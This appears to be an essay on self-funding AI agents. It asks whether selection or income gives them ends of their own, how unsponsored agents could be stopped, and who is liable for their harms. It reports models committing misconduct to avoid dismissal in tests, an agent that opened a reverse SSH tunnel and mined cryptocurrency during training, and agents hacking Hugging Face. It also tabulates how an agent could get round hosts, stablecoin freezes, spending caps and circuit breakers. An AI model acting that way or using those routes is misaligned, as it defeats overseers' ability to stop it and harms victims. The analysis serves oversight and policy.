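Selection can also give an AI purposes that no developer wrote. Suppose some instances in a lineage say in their emails that they need money to "survive". Recipients give these instances slightly more, so the instances can start more copies of themselves, and after enough generations nearly every instance says it. This can happen without anyone planning it or any instance knowing why it says this.

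The philosopher Larry Wright would say that the phrase has a function. In *Functions* (1973), he proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. The heart's function is to pump blood, because that explains why animals have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them. Similarly, getting donations would explain why the phrase is in the emails, while making recipients uneasy might only be a side effect.

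Ruth Millikan developed a more detailed account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She defines a trait's proper function as the effect of earlier copies that explains why the trait kept being copied. A trait can have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function. The phrase about survival could likewise have the function of getting donations even if only one email in a thousand brings in money.

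Wright's account may assign functions to too many things. In 1976, Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas and passes out before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, so by Wright's definition its function is to knock him out. An abandoned agent might keep running because its monthly bill is too small for its owner to notice, but it would be odd to say that the function of the small bill is to keep the owner from noticing. Millikan's account avoids this result because neither the leak nor the bill has ancestors.

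For the same reason, a single agent can't acquire selected functions just by covering its own costs for years. Those functions come from a history of copying in which some variants did better than others. A sponsor can pay for that history, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Self-funding matters because it can remove the person who chooses among the variants, and the lineage could then acquire functions nobody wants. There is little reason to think any existing lineage has done this yet, since even Spore.fun's was tiny and people kept intervening in it.

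A function is also different from an end. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart isn't trying to do anything. Functions needn't match the ends of the whole organism. People evolved a sex drive because it led to children, but many people use contraception. If an instance's emails have the function of getting donations, it doesn't follow that the instance wants donations.

Millikan would see a closer connection, because she explains desires through functions. Roughly, a desire for food is an inner state whose function is to help get the animal to eat. Suppose a lineage evolved an inner state that registers a low balance and sets off a search for work, and that this state spread because it kept earlier instances solvent. On her theory, it might count as a desire to stay solvent, even though no developer wrote it. This is probably the most promising way for a lineage to acquire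 ends of its own. But someone would have to find such a state inside the program and show why it spread. Higher earnings alone would not establish either.

### Choosing one's own ends

A bacterium has ends in the minimal enactive sense, but it can't question them. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes systems that only regulate themselves from authentic ones, whose reactions also depend on what they have experienced and learned as individuals. Single-celled organisms only regulate themselves, while humans can also govern themselves. An agent program with a memory may go somewhat beyond the single cell, since Spore.fun's Adam and Eve seem to have reacted differently partly because of what each had read on X.

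By personal autonomy, most philosophers mean self-government. Immanuel Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a will is autonomous when it gives itself its own law, a principle that it could also want everyone to follow. It is not autonomous if it takes its law from something it happens to want. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. A self-funding agent that does honest work only because customers come back is in the same position.

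On Kant's account, an agent that lives by the rule "stay solvent" isn't autonomous, and neither is a rich man who lives only for money. Automaton's first law puts avoiding harm above survival, which looks more promising, but Conway Research wrote the law and the automaton can't edit the file. Kant would ask whether the automaton could recognise the law as right and adopt it for that reason.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) sets a less demanding standard, based on wanting to have the desires one acts on. He compares three addicts who crave a drug. The first wishes the craving didn't move him, the second is glad it does, and the third has no attitude towards it. Frankfurt calls someone like the third addict a wanton, and he thinks all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children are wantons. An agent that pursues income without any attitude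 towards that goal would be a wanton at most.

Frankfurt cares less about who wrote the goal, because he thinks people can make a desire their own by identifying with it, wherever it came from. So a developer's rule could in principle become the agent's own, though it is unclear whether rewriting its instructions would be enough for the agent to make it so.

An economically independent AI agent does not gain ends of its own just by finding a better way to earn money, or by changing its goal by accident. But suppose a translation agent adds a rule against working for casinos, gives up a third of its income as a result, and keeps the rule when a casino offers to pay double. That would look much more like judging a goal and rejecting part of it. The agent would have to do this consistently, because a language model can produce a moving speech about its values in one run and the opposite in the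 next.

Even a consistent rule against casinos might come from the company that trained the model. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines that brainwashers secretly give Beth, an easygoing philosopher, the values of her hard-working colleague Ann. Beth now fully endorses working all day, but Mele denies that she is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own values. A model resembles Beth if its training gave it both its goals and its approval of them. It also resembles a child, because it had no earlier values for the training to override. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and nobody has a test that would settle them.

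An agent with its own money can keep its instructions when a sponsor threatens to stop paying unless they change. But an agent with a surplus of $2 a day can't afford to keep following a principle that costs it $3 a day. Competition could force an agent to put solvency first more strictly than most sponsors would. A reserve of money gives an agent more room to pursue other ends, but a generous sponsor can provide that reserve just as well as the market can.

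The fully self-sovereign agent that Qu and colleagues describe governs its finances but doesn't rewrite its top-level goals, so by this standard it doesn't govern its ends.

### Children, friars and slaves

Economic independence can't be necessary for having ends of one's own, because many people have ends without it. A four-year-old who pays for nothing can still want to build a tower. The Franciscan rule of 1223 forbade friars to accept money. They lived by work and begging, but a friar who gives up his property for God has chosen his ends more deliberately than most people with a salary.

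Defenders of the enactive approach can reply that the child and the friar still maintain themselves biologically, whereas a program's only equivalent of a metabolism is its income. The distinction is fair, and it lets them keep the claim that some form of self-maintenance is necessary, but it doesn't show that the maintenance has to be financial. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for habits and other patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves. An agent that writes notes, acts on them and then writes similar notes might develop such a pattern even if a sponsor paid all its costs.

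A person can earn money while being someone else's property, as some Roman slaves did. A master could let a slave run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. The slave traded with it, sometimes bought other slaves, and in some cases saved enough to buy his freedom. The master still owned both the slave and the fund, and could take the fund back. The slave had ends of his own, but he had them before he received the money.

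In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called a slave a living tool. He added that a master can't be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. This undermines his description, because he admits that the "tool" is also someone with a life of his own. Calling something a tool describes how others use it, which doesn't settle whether it has ends. A program could likewise have ends while being used as a tool, and it could lack them even if it were nobody's tool.

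Hu and Fangting compare an agent whose owner has died to a feral animal. The comparison works well in one respect, since both have lost the owner who was responsible for them. But a house cat already wants food before it runs away, so losing its owner doesn't give it ends of its own. A program that had no ends while its owner was alive would have to get them from something other than the owner's death.

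### Things that pay their own way

If economic independence were enough to give a system ends of its own, anything that covered its costs would have them. *The Agent Economy* comes close to treating it as enough when it describes agents as "genuine economic peers to humans" that own assets, make binding agreements and bear their own costs and benefits. This reasonably describes taking part in a market, but much simpler systems can do most of these things.

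Bitcoin's network has paid for its own computing since 2009. About every ten minutes, it issues new coins to one of the miners, the computers that compete to add blocks of payments to the record. The miners keep the record secure, which helps give the coins their value, and this value attracts miners. The software also adjusts the difficulty of mining after every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks. If the blocks took four weeks because miners left, the software halves the difficulty, and mining becomes worthwhile again for those that remain.

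The cryptographer Ralph Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, called Bitcoin the first example of a new form of life, partly because it can pay people to keep it alive. Bitcoin fits the idea of a self-maintaining network at least as well as an automaton does, but hardly anyone thinks Bitcoin *wants* more miners. One can reply that its designer's fixed formula controls mining difficulty, so its norm comes from outside. The same reply applies to Automaton's survival tiers.

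Artists have designed similar systems. terra0, proposed in 2016 by Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire, would use a blockchain program to sell licences to cut a forest's trees, repay the people who set it up, and eventually make the forest its own owner. Primavera De Filippi's Plantoids are metal flowers that collect donations in cryptocurrency and, when they have enough, pay artists to make more Plantoids. A terra0 forest would own property and a Plantoid can pay for new Plantoids, but both follow short rules that their makers wrote.

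The table applies the criteria to these cases and to companies.

| Case | Covers its costs | Maintains itself | Functions nobody designed | Can reflect on its ends | Has ends of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Uses no money | Yes | Yes | No | In the minimal enactive sense |
| Young child | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Franciscan friar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roman slave with a *peculium* | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
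| Bitcoin's network | Yes | Largely | Possibly | No | Doubtful |
| terra0, as proposed | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Plantoid | From donations | No | Possibly, over generations | No | No |
| Company that only collects rent | Yes | Hardly | No | No | Only its owner's |
| Large company | Usually | Partly | Probably | Through its people | Arguably |
| Sponsored agent program | No | No | Only in a lineage | Not shown | Not shown |
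| Self-funding agent | Yes | Partly | Only in a lineage | Not shown | Not shown |

Companies are the best comparison for a self-funding agent, because they can earn money, own property and outlive their founders. The law treats them as persons, but this doesn't decide whether they have ends. A company that owns one building and collects the rent can pay its costs for decades while its owner does almost nothing, yet it has no purpose beyond the owner's.

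A large company has a better claim to ends of its own. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* compares the intention-based account of agency with the enactive one, and argues that only the enactive account can show that a system that includes humans is an autonomous agent. Others think that a group can have its own intentions when its decision procedures lead to conclusions that no single member would have chosen.

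Nokia began as a Finnish pulp mill in 1865 and later became the world's largest maker of mobile phones, which its founder can't have intended. Its income made this possible, but the new aim came from people inside the company who argued about what it should do and had the power to change it. A self-funding agent that has lost its developer still has income but no longer has such people, so any new aim would have to come from the program itself or from whatever the market rewards.

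## Risks of agents that no sponsor funds, and the points where they can be stopped

A program can be hard to stop even if it has no goals of its own. With a self-funding agent, the more immediate problem is that someone who wants it stopped has to find out about it and then act.

### What happens when everyone forgets a program

A sponsor can switch a program off or stop paying for it. In an emergency, only switching it off is much use, because the program may have enough money in reserve to keep running after payments stop. The iLands agent Pip wrote in September 2026 that it had credits for about two and a half months, so it could have kept running until late November without receiving any more money.

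An agent that depends on a sponsor's payments can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Companies regularly lose track of software. The employee who set it up leaves, and after a year nobody remembers what it does. Sooner or later a credit card expires or an accountant cancels an unexplained bill, and the program stops. In the same situation, a self-funding agent keeps running until somebody notices it, decides to stop it and finds a way to do so.

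Suppose developers abandon 1,000 agents that have their own wallets. Twenty of them sell translations at a profit, five run profitable scams, and the rest lose money. A few years later, only the 25 profitable ones are still running. The share running scams has risen from 0.5% to 20%, although no agent has changed or copied itself. If the agents had depended on their developers' credit cards, almost none would be left.

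Customers have some of the power a sponsor would have, because an agent without customers runs out of money. But unlike a sponsor, who can end the funding alone, customers would all have to stop buying. If the agent runs a scam, its victims don't know that their money pays for its servers.

### Solvency as an instruction and as a means

An agent that has to pay its own bills has a constant reason to look for money. Conway Research wrote this aim into Automaton, but a system might develop it without being told to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to tend, among other things, to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently "unless explicitly counteracted".

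A system that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it if nobody shuts the system down and it has more money and computers, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running and gather resources. AI researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals. They use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones.

Suppose an agent's goal is to translate as many old novels as possible, and nobody has told it to earn money. It has $400, and each novel costs $40 in model calls. If it spends everything on novels, it translates ten and stops. If it spends $200 on novels and $200 on finding paid work that brings in a surplus of $2 a day, it translates five novels now and another every 20 days. After 100 days it has also translated ten, and from then on it is ahead.

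Omohundro's argument is weaker for goals that an agent can finish. An agent told to translate ten particular novels would have no reason to earn anything, and no reason to keep running after the tenth. But an agent can never finish staying solvent, because there will always be another bill. An agent whose final aim was to stay solvent would have a reason to resist a creator who wanted to close it down, even if its work was done.

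An instruction is easier to remove than an aim that the program has worked out from some other goal, because people can find it and delete it. They can also give it an end date, such as "earn money until 31 December, then return what is left and stop". Yet the developers of self-funding agents seem likely to write open-ended instructions, such as to pursue the long-term survival or steady revenue that Qu and colleagues have in mind. Omohundro warned that a system might acquire such aims even if its goal was harmless, but these developers would be building them in deliberately.

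### How models behave under threat

Omohundro wrote about systems that consistently pursue a goal, which language models may not do. Researchers have therefore put models in situations where doing the right thing endangers their survival.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world where agents used up energy, could look for more and could attack one another. GPT-4o's attack rate was 83.3% when the researchers presented the situation as survival, but only 16.7% when they presented it as a game. They interpret the high rate as evidence of a genuine survival instinct. To me the drop looks more like evidence that the model was continuing whatever kind of story it was given, because a system that wanted to survive probably wouldn't attack less just because the situation was called a game.

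In another part of the study, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure, a task that put their survival at risk. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction every time. This is evidence against a strong drive for self-protection in those models. It is less reassuring when an agent is told to survive, because a model that reliably follows instructions would also reliably try to stay solvent.

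*Survive at All Costs* (2026) begins with an agent that works for a company and faces dismissal if the company keeps losing money. The agent did its job properly in normal conditions but engaged in misconduct under this threat. The researchers then built 1,000 test cases with different jobs and threats, and concluded that widely used models may behave in risky ways to preserve themselves.

All of these situations were invented, and a model may be playing a role in them. But Automaton's prompt gives the model much the same role on every turn, with a falling balance and tiers named "critical" and "dead". If this framing alone can make a model more aggressive, developers could reduce the risk with little effort by reporting the balance in neutral language.

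### The ROME agent and the cryptocurrency miner

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case outside simulation. The team trained a model called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. ROME attempted its tasks in sandboxes on Alibaba's cloud computers.

The cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was attempting to reach parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The times of the alerts matched episodes in the team's records when the agent was using tools and running code.

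In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected computer that lets an outside computer in. The team also found that the agent had used processors intended for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Its evidence that the traffic came from the agent's episodes is fairly good, because the firewall data match the training records. The evidence is weaker for the word "instrumental", which implies that the agent mined because money would help it do something else. The account of the incident doesn't mention a wallet that the agent controlled, a plan for the money or any reasoning about it. It also doesn't include the number of episodes.

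The traffic may have a less dramatic explanation. ROME had learned from about a million software projects, and a model that tries things at random during training might well reproduce a mining script it has seen. ROME might also have run infected software, since malicious programs often mine cryptocurrency and open tunnels. The team writes that the agent initiated the steps that "led to" the traffic, which would be true in either case.

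The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* overstates the evidence, because the agent was still on Alibaba's servers when the firewall detected it. The same article mentions an OpenClaw agent that, according to its developer, decided to look for a job without being prompted. That is closer to what Omohundro predicted, but it is only an anecdote.

ROME wasn't funding itself either. Mining on rented processors usually costs more than it brings in, so it is profitable mainly when someone else pays for the processors, as Alibaba did here. The team responded by collecting examples of security problems, hiding similar problems in ordinary tasks and training the model on demonstrations of how to handle them safely.

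Agents have also overstepped their limits with no prospect of income. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days and coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An income is therefore not what makes agents misbehave, but it removes one way of dealing with them, which is to cut off their funding.

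### When crime pays better than work

Earning an income also gives an agent a reason to misbehave if illegal work pays best. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to keep up its revenue may discover this even if its developer intended it to do honest work. People already use language models for spam and for phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money. Unlike ordinary malicious software, which mostly repeats what its author wrote, an agent could keep adjusting its messages based on what works.

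Suppose an honest instance earns a surplus of $2 a day and lasts 500 days, while an instance that sends false invoices earns $50 a day and lasts 20 days before a host shuts it down. Both collect $1,000. If the host takes 30 days, the fraudulent instance collects $1,500. Fast takedowns matter even more for abandoned agents than for human criminals, because a human fraudster also risks prison, while an abandoned agent can lose only its balance and its remaining time.

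In 2025, Anthropic reported that simulated gains from exploiting flaws in smart contracts could cover the cost of running the models that found the flaws.

Shutting down an agent may not end the harm it causes. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a hypothetical operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. In most cases nobody, including its creator, can delete a smart contract, so the scheme could keep attracting victims after a host had shut down the agent.

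Smart contracts may also help an agent recruit accomplices. A contract can release payment automatically once someone proves the job is done, so the accomplice doesn't have to trust the agent or know what it is. Others could help unknowingly, such as a company that sells computing to anyone who pays. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website where agents already hire people for tasks in the physical world, and fear that an agent could use such services to run an illegal business.

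Marino and Juels concede that critics may see these as familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit. They reply that agents can operate in large numbers, make their own errors and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. I think the critics are right about the individual crimes, because a pyramid scheme costs its victims the same whoever wrote it. But police can usually end a scheme by arresting the people who run it, which doesn't work if an abandoned program runs it.

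Safety training should help, because a model that refuses to write false invoices won't learn how profitable they are. Qu and colleagues think this training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the incentive to commit fraud remains as long as the agent runs. Competition among copies could also favour the less scrupulous ones.

### What an unstoppable agent would need

Researchers worried about such agents before anyone built Automaton. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a loop in which an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies itself and improves itself, so that a growing number of copies earns even more. Pan and colleagues treat copying as the core of this scenario. In 2024, METR described a similar scenario called "rogue replication", in which agents that no human controls build up income and computing power and spread so widely that the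 authorities can't shut them all down.

The IC3 survey by Allen and colleagues uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Somebody might release one on purpose, perhaps maliciously, or an agent that sells an ordinary service might escape from its sandbox and copy itself.

In METR's scenario, the agents survive because there are so many copies that no one can stop them all, though a host can stop any one of them. The IC3 definition could also cover a single agent on a decentralised network that no company runs. Such an agent would probably need copies too, because the owner of each machine can still unplug it.

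The table combines the replication abilities that the UK AI Security Institute tests with what else an agent would need to last.

| Step | What has happened so far | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model | Agents have installed open models on other computers | An agent stealing the weights of a leading private model |
| Earn money | Small payments for services and a few windfalls from tokens | A steady surplus without human help |
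| Obtain a computer | Alby's agent bought a server, and agents in tests broke into easy targets | An agent doing this repeatedly against ordinary defences |
| Start a working copy | The best agents usually succeed once they control the computer | A long line of copies, each starting the next |
| Outlast takedowns | Some agents avoided an automatic shutdown process in a test | An agent outlasting people who are determined to stop it |
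| Do all of this in sequence | Nothing comparable outside tests | The whole sequence |

The survey states that copying to outside computers "remains out of reach". It relies on tests from 2025, in which models had particular trouble with identity checks. Experiments by Air and colleagues in May 2026 have made this out of date, at least for poorly protected computers. Identity checks also don't stop an agent that buys from companies that don't ask for a name. Lack of income now looks like the largest obstacle. A lineage that can copy itself but can't pay for the copies has to steal its computing, which gives the victims a reason to hunt it down.

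The survey describes the possible harm as severe, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. But Anthropic keeps that model's weights private, so for now an agent can't easily be both among the most capable and among the hardest to stop.

Marino and Juels reach conclusions similar to the survey's, but Juels was also one of the survey's two editors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

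### Who can stop what

A self-funding agent still has suppliers, and each of them can refuse to serve it.

| Stopping point | What it can halt | What carries on | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All use of its models, by one agent or by everyone | The server, the wallet and any smart contracts | Switch to an open model from another seller |
| Host | Every instance on its computers, however rich | Copies elsewhere and smart contracts | Keep copies with several hosts |
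| Domain registrar | The agent's website and the email addresses that use its domain | The program and its wallet | Register another name or use a marketplace profile |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its tokens from particular addresses | The program, until its prepaid services run out | Hold other currencies |
| Exchange | Conversion into ordinary money, and withdrawals from wallets it manages | Direct payments between blockchain addresses | Spend cryptocurrency without converting it |
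| Blockchain | Almost nothing in normal operation | Payments and smart contracts | No need to |

A model provider can act faster than anyone else. If all the instances of a lineage rent the same private model, its provider can cut them off within minutes, wherever they run. The developer of an open model can't do this, because it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Any company with suitable processors can then sell access to the model.

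The sellers can still refuse to serve an agent, but this stops it only if they all refuse. Suppose 20 companies offer the same open model, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising and refusing a particular scam agent. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each company has a 99% chance, the figure rises to 82%. With one private provider, the chance of stopping the agent would be the full 90%.

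The host has the most direct control because it can cut the power, however much money the agent has. The host may also detect a problem first, as Alibaba's firewall did with ROME. Qu and colleagues suggest that providers watch for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing. A sealed TEE would hide the program's contents from the host but not its network traffic or its orders for new servers. However, the host can stop only what runs on its own machines.

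A registrar sells internet domain names and can suspend them. Suspension would cut a shop off from its customers until they found it again, but it would hardly affect an agent that trades tokens.

When an agent has no sponsor that could stop funding it, a stablecoin issuer can come closest to cutting off its money. According to Allen and colleagues, x402 and similar protocols use stablecoins for the overwhelming majority of payments, and the two leading issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain, but an agent can't pay for servers with frozen tokens, even if its key still works.

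Freezing an agent's money has limits too. The agent keeps running on whatever it has already paid for, and it can move its money to a new address if it acts before the issuer does. It can also hold a currency that no company issues, though the prices of such currencies tend to be unstable, which makes it harder to budget for next month's server. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins have remained popular with money launderers despite the freezes.

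Exchanges have been the main target of regulation. The US agency FinCEN decided in 2013 that companies exchanging virtual currency were money transmitters, with the legal duties that follow, but that ordinary users were not. Exchanges are a good place to catch human criminals, who eventually need dollars for expenses such as rent. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on servers never has to convert it to dollars, but its suppliers usually do, because power companies rarely accept stablecoins.

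The blockchain itself is the hardest place to intervene. Hu and Fangting cite The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a smart contract on Ethereum. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the contract to take money out of the fund. To undo this, Ethereum's users had to adopt new rules for the whole network (a hard fork), and some refused. A community might do this to reverse an enormous theft, but it won't do it to stop an agent that sends false invoices.

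### Spending caps, co-signatures, identifiers and circuit breakers

Developers and services can also restrict an agent in advance. Reputation can't replace these restrictions because, as Allen and colleagues argue, an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm.

A spending cap limits how much an agent can pay out in a given period. Marino and Juels describe an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker cryptocurrency worth $100,000 because the attacker had slipped it a command. Nobody could reverse either payment, but a cap of $200 a day would have limited each loss to $200.

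An agent that can edit its own code may be able to remove a spending cap from it, but not one in a smart contract that holds the money. Even then, the agent can generate a second address without a cap and ask its customers to pay there. A cap also applies to the amount of a payment and not its purpose, so it treats $23 for a day of phishing the same as $23 for a day of translation. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that contracts which enforce spending limits therefore need to work with controls outside the blockchain, such as wallet policies and logs.

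If a person has to co-sign an agent's payments, the agent will again stop by default, because it eventually can't spend once that person loses interest. But approving 1,000 one-cent payments a day at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours, and a tired person would soon approve them without checking. Marino and Juels warn that agents might also learn to trick people into approving payments. A monthly allowance would be more practical because the person would sign only once a month. A forgotten agent would still run out of money within a few weeks, unless it had income at another address.

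Agent identifiers would let services recognise a particular agent and refuse to deal with it. Marino and Juels propose that exchanges and wallet companies monitor agents' known accounts and look for patterns that suggest an unregistered agent. Mao and colleagues say ERC-8004 also provides spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's permissions, but the standard itself specifies only registries. A banned agent could register again under a new identifier or pretend to be a person. Qu and colleagues suggest tests to distinguish people from programs, but an agent with money could hire a person to pass them.

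Circuit breakers suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual or does something other than what it has declared. Stock exchanges similarly stop trading when prices fall too quickly. If an agent normally spends $23 a day and the breaker acts at $100, a thief can't take $5,000 at once, but he could still take $70 a day without triggering it and reach $5,000 in 72 days. Someone also has to decide whether to restart the agent after a false alarm. Spore.fun's kill switch worked somewhat like a circuit breaker, but it responded to a falling token price, so it would have shut down an unpopular agent but not a popular one that was committing fraud.

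A developer who wants an agent to be unstoppable will leave out all of these restrictions, so they protect careful owners from their agents' mistakes more than they protect the public from abandoned agents. Services could require the restrictions, for instance by selling computing only to agents with a cap and a co-signer, but agents without them would then look for services that don't require them.

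Qu and colleagues also suggest making fully automated activity slightly more expensive. A fee of five cents for each unsolicited email would hardly bother most people, but an agent with a surplus of $2 a day could afford only 40 such emails a day. The fee would have greatly reduced the iLands agents' appeals for money, and it would work without identifying which senders are agents. However, email providers around the world would have to be persuaded to charge it.

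### Does control affect only how common such agents are?

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. They answer that agents can spread over several providers and countries, and that an agent with a wallet does not depend on any single sponsor. They conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence".

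Nobody can rule out that an agent without a sponsor is running somewhere. But control can make the difference between an agent that lasts a weekend and a lineage that lasts for decades.

With a spawn rate *a* and a takedown rate *b* as before, suppose that developers also launch *L* new agents a day. A population of *N* instances then changes by *L* + *aN* − *bN* a day on average. If *b* is greater than *a*, the population settles where this change is zero:

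*N* = *L*/(*b* − *a*)

With one launch a day and *a* = 0.10, a takedown rate *b* of 0.11 leaves an average of 100 instances, 0.15 leaves 20, and 0.30 leaves five. In all three cases every lineage eventually dies out, so the population lasts only as long as people keep launching new agents. If *b* falls below 0.10, the population keeps growing even if the launches stop.

So control can in principle eliminate such agents, but only if people also stop launching them. Qu and colleagues doubt that they will, because some people would release agents out of curiosity, ideology or malice whatever the law says. This seems right, and it makes their claim true in practice. But the harm from spam, fraud and pressure on freelancers' wages depends mostly on how common the agents are, so the claim is less discouraging than it sounds.

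Keeping these agents rare gives less protection against harms that a single agent could cause. Qu and colleagues warn that even rare agents could have a disproportionate effect, as early malicious software did. Control can still help by limiting what the agents can do. An agent that has to avoid the leading model companies, the large clouds and the main stablecoins will usually have a weaker model, less reliable computers and fewer customers.

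The calculation hides one serious weakness, because *b* is an average. Suppose most hosts take down instances at a rate of 0.30 a day, but a few careless or unwilling ones do so at only 0.05. With *a* = 0.10, a lineage that stays with these few hosts can grow, no matter how strict the others are. Authorities would have to put pressure on the few. Those hosts may be out of reach of the police in the victims' countries, but they have to pay for electricity and processors, so an exchange or a stablecoin issuer might be able to reach them.

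## Who owns the agent's money and who answers for its harm

Stopping an agent doesn't compensate the people it has harmed, who need somebody to sue and money to collect. Nobody can sue a program, even one that earns money, and the money in its wallet legally belongs to someone else.

### Holding a key and owning the money

Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend what is in it, but ownership is a right that courts enforce against other people. A thief who copies the key can empty the wallet, but a court can order him to return the money. An owner who loses the only copy of the key still owns the money but can't spend it. In the UK, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that digital assets such as cryptocurrency can be property. The remaining question is who owns the contents of an agent's wallet.

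An AI agent can't own the money it earns. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that commonly includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. AI systems don't have legal personality. Someone who sends $20 to an agent's address for a portrait is therefore paying whoever is behind the agent. That is probably the person who runs it, though a platform's terms may divide the income differently. The coins in a vending machine belong to the machine's owner in the same way. If the agent got the money by fraud, the victim may have a claim to it.

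*The Agent Economy* proposes giving agents cryptographic identifiers, which it claims would establish each one as a "distinct legal and digital entity". An identifier can make an agent a distinct digital entity, but legal status has to come from a legislature or a court. The paper also proposes using smart contracts as the court when one agent hires another. That could work when both parties have deposited money in the contract, but it doesn't help a stranger who receives a false invoice, because he never agreed to the contract and nobody deposited money for him.

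People can avoid the problem by having somebody else own the money for the agent's purposes. Under the charitable trust that Andy Ayrey considered for Truth Terminal, for example, the trustees would have owned the bot's cryptocurrency and had a legal duty to use it as the trust's rules required. The bot would have had no right to the money, and the trustees could have overruled it.

### Who answers for an AI system today

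An AI system can't be a defendant, so a victim has to find a person or company to sue. According to the Law Commission, the defendant in England and Wales could be the model's developer, the company that built the model into a product, the seller or the user, and it may be hard to tell which of them owed the victim a duty of care. A statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, also starts from the position that AI has no legal personality but that people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to its use, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

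American courts also look for a human or corporate defendant. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in Florida in which a federal judge refused to dismiss a product liability claim against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable.

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still use other defences, including that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the blame. Suppose a developer abandons a translation agent in California and it later starts sending false invoices. The developer can't argue that the program did this on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have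 expected it from a translation agent, or that the host shares the blame because it ignored a month of complaints.

The Law Commission discusses foreseeability using the example of a cleaning robot that injures a baby. The robot had passed an enormous number of tests, and nobody knows why it injured the baby. A court could still call the injury foreseeable, because a robot that moves around a home might hurt a child somehow, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they weren't negligent, and the family may get nothing. A developer who gives an agent a wallet, tells it to earn as much as it can and then stops watching would find it harder to claim he took every reasonable precaution.

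A 2024 European Union directive on product liability counts software, including AI, as a product, and will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, which is relevant to agents that change themselves.

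The directive would nevertheless miss much of the harm that self-funding agents are likely to do. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money that someone loses to a false invoice. It also exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. This could protect a hobbyist who publishes an agent's code, but probably not a company such as Conway Research that also sells the servers. Claims normally expire after ten years, and a profitable agent could run for longer. If no liable company still exists, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but they don't have to. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but dropped it in 2025.

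### Laws that say an AI is not a person

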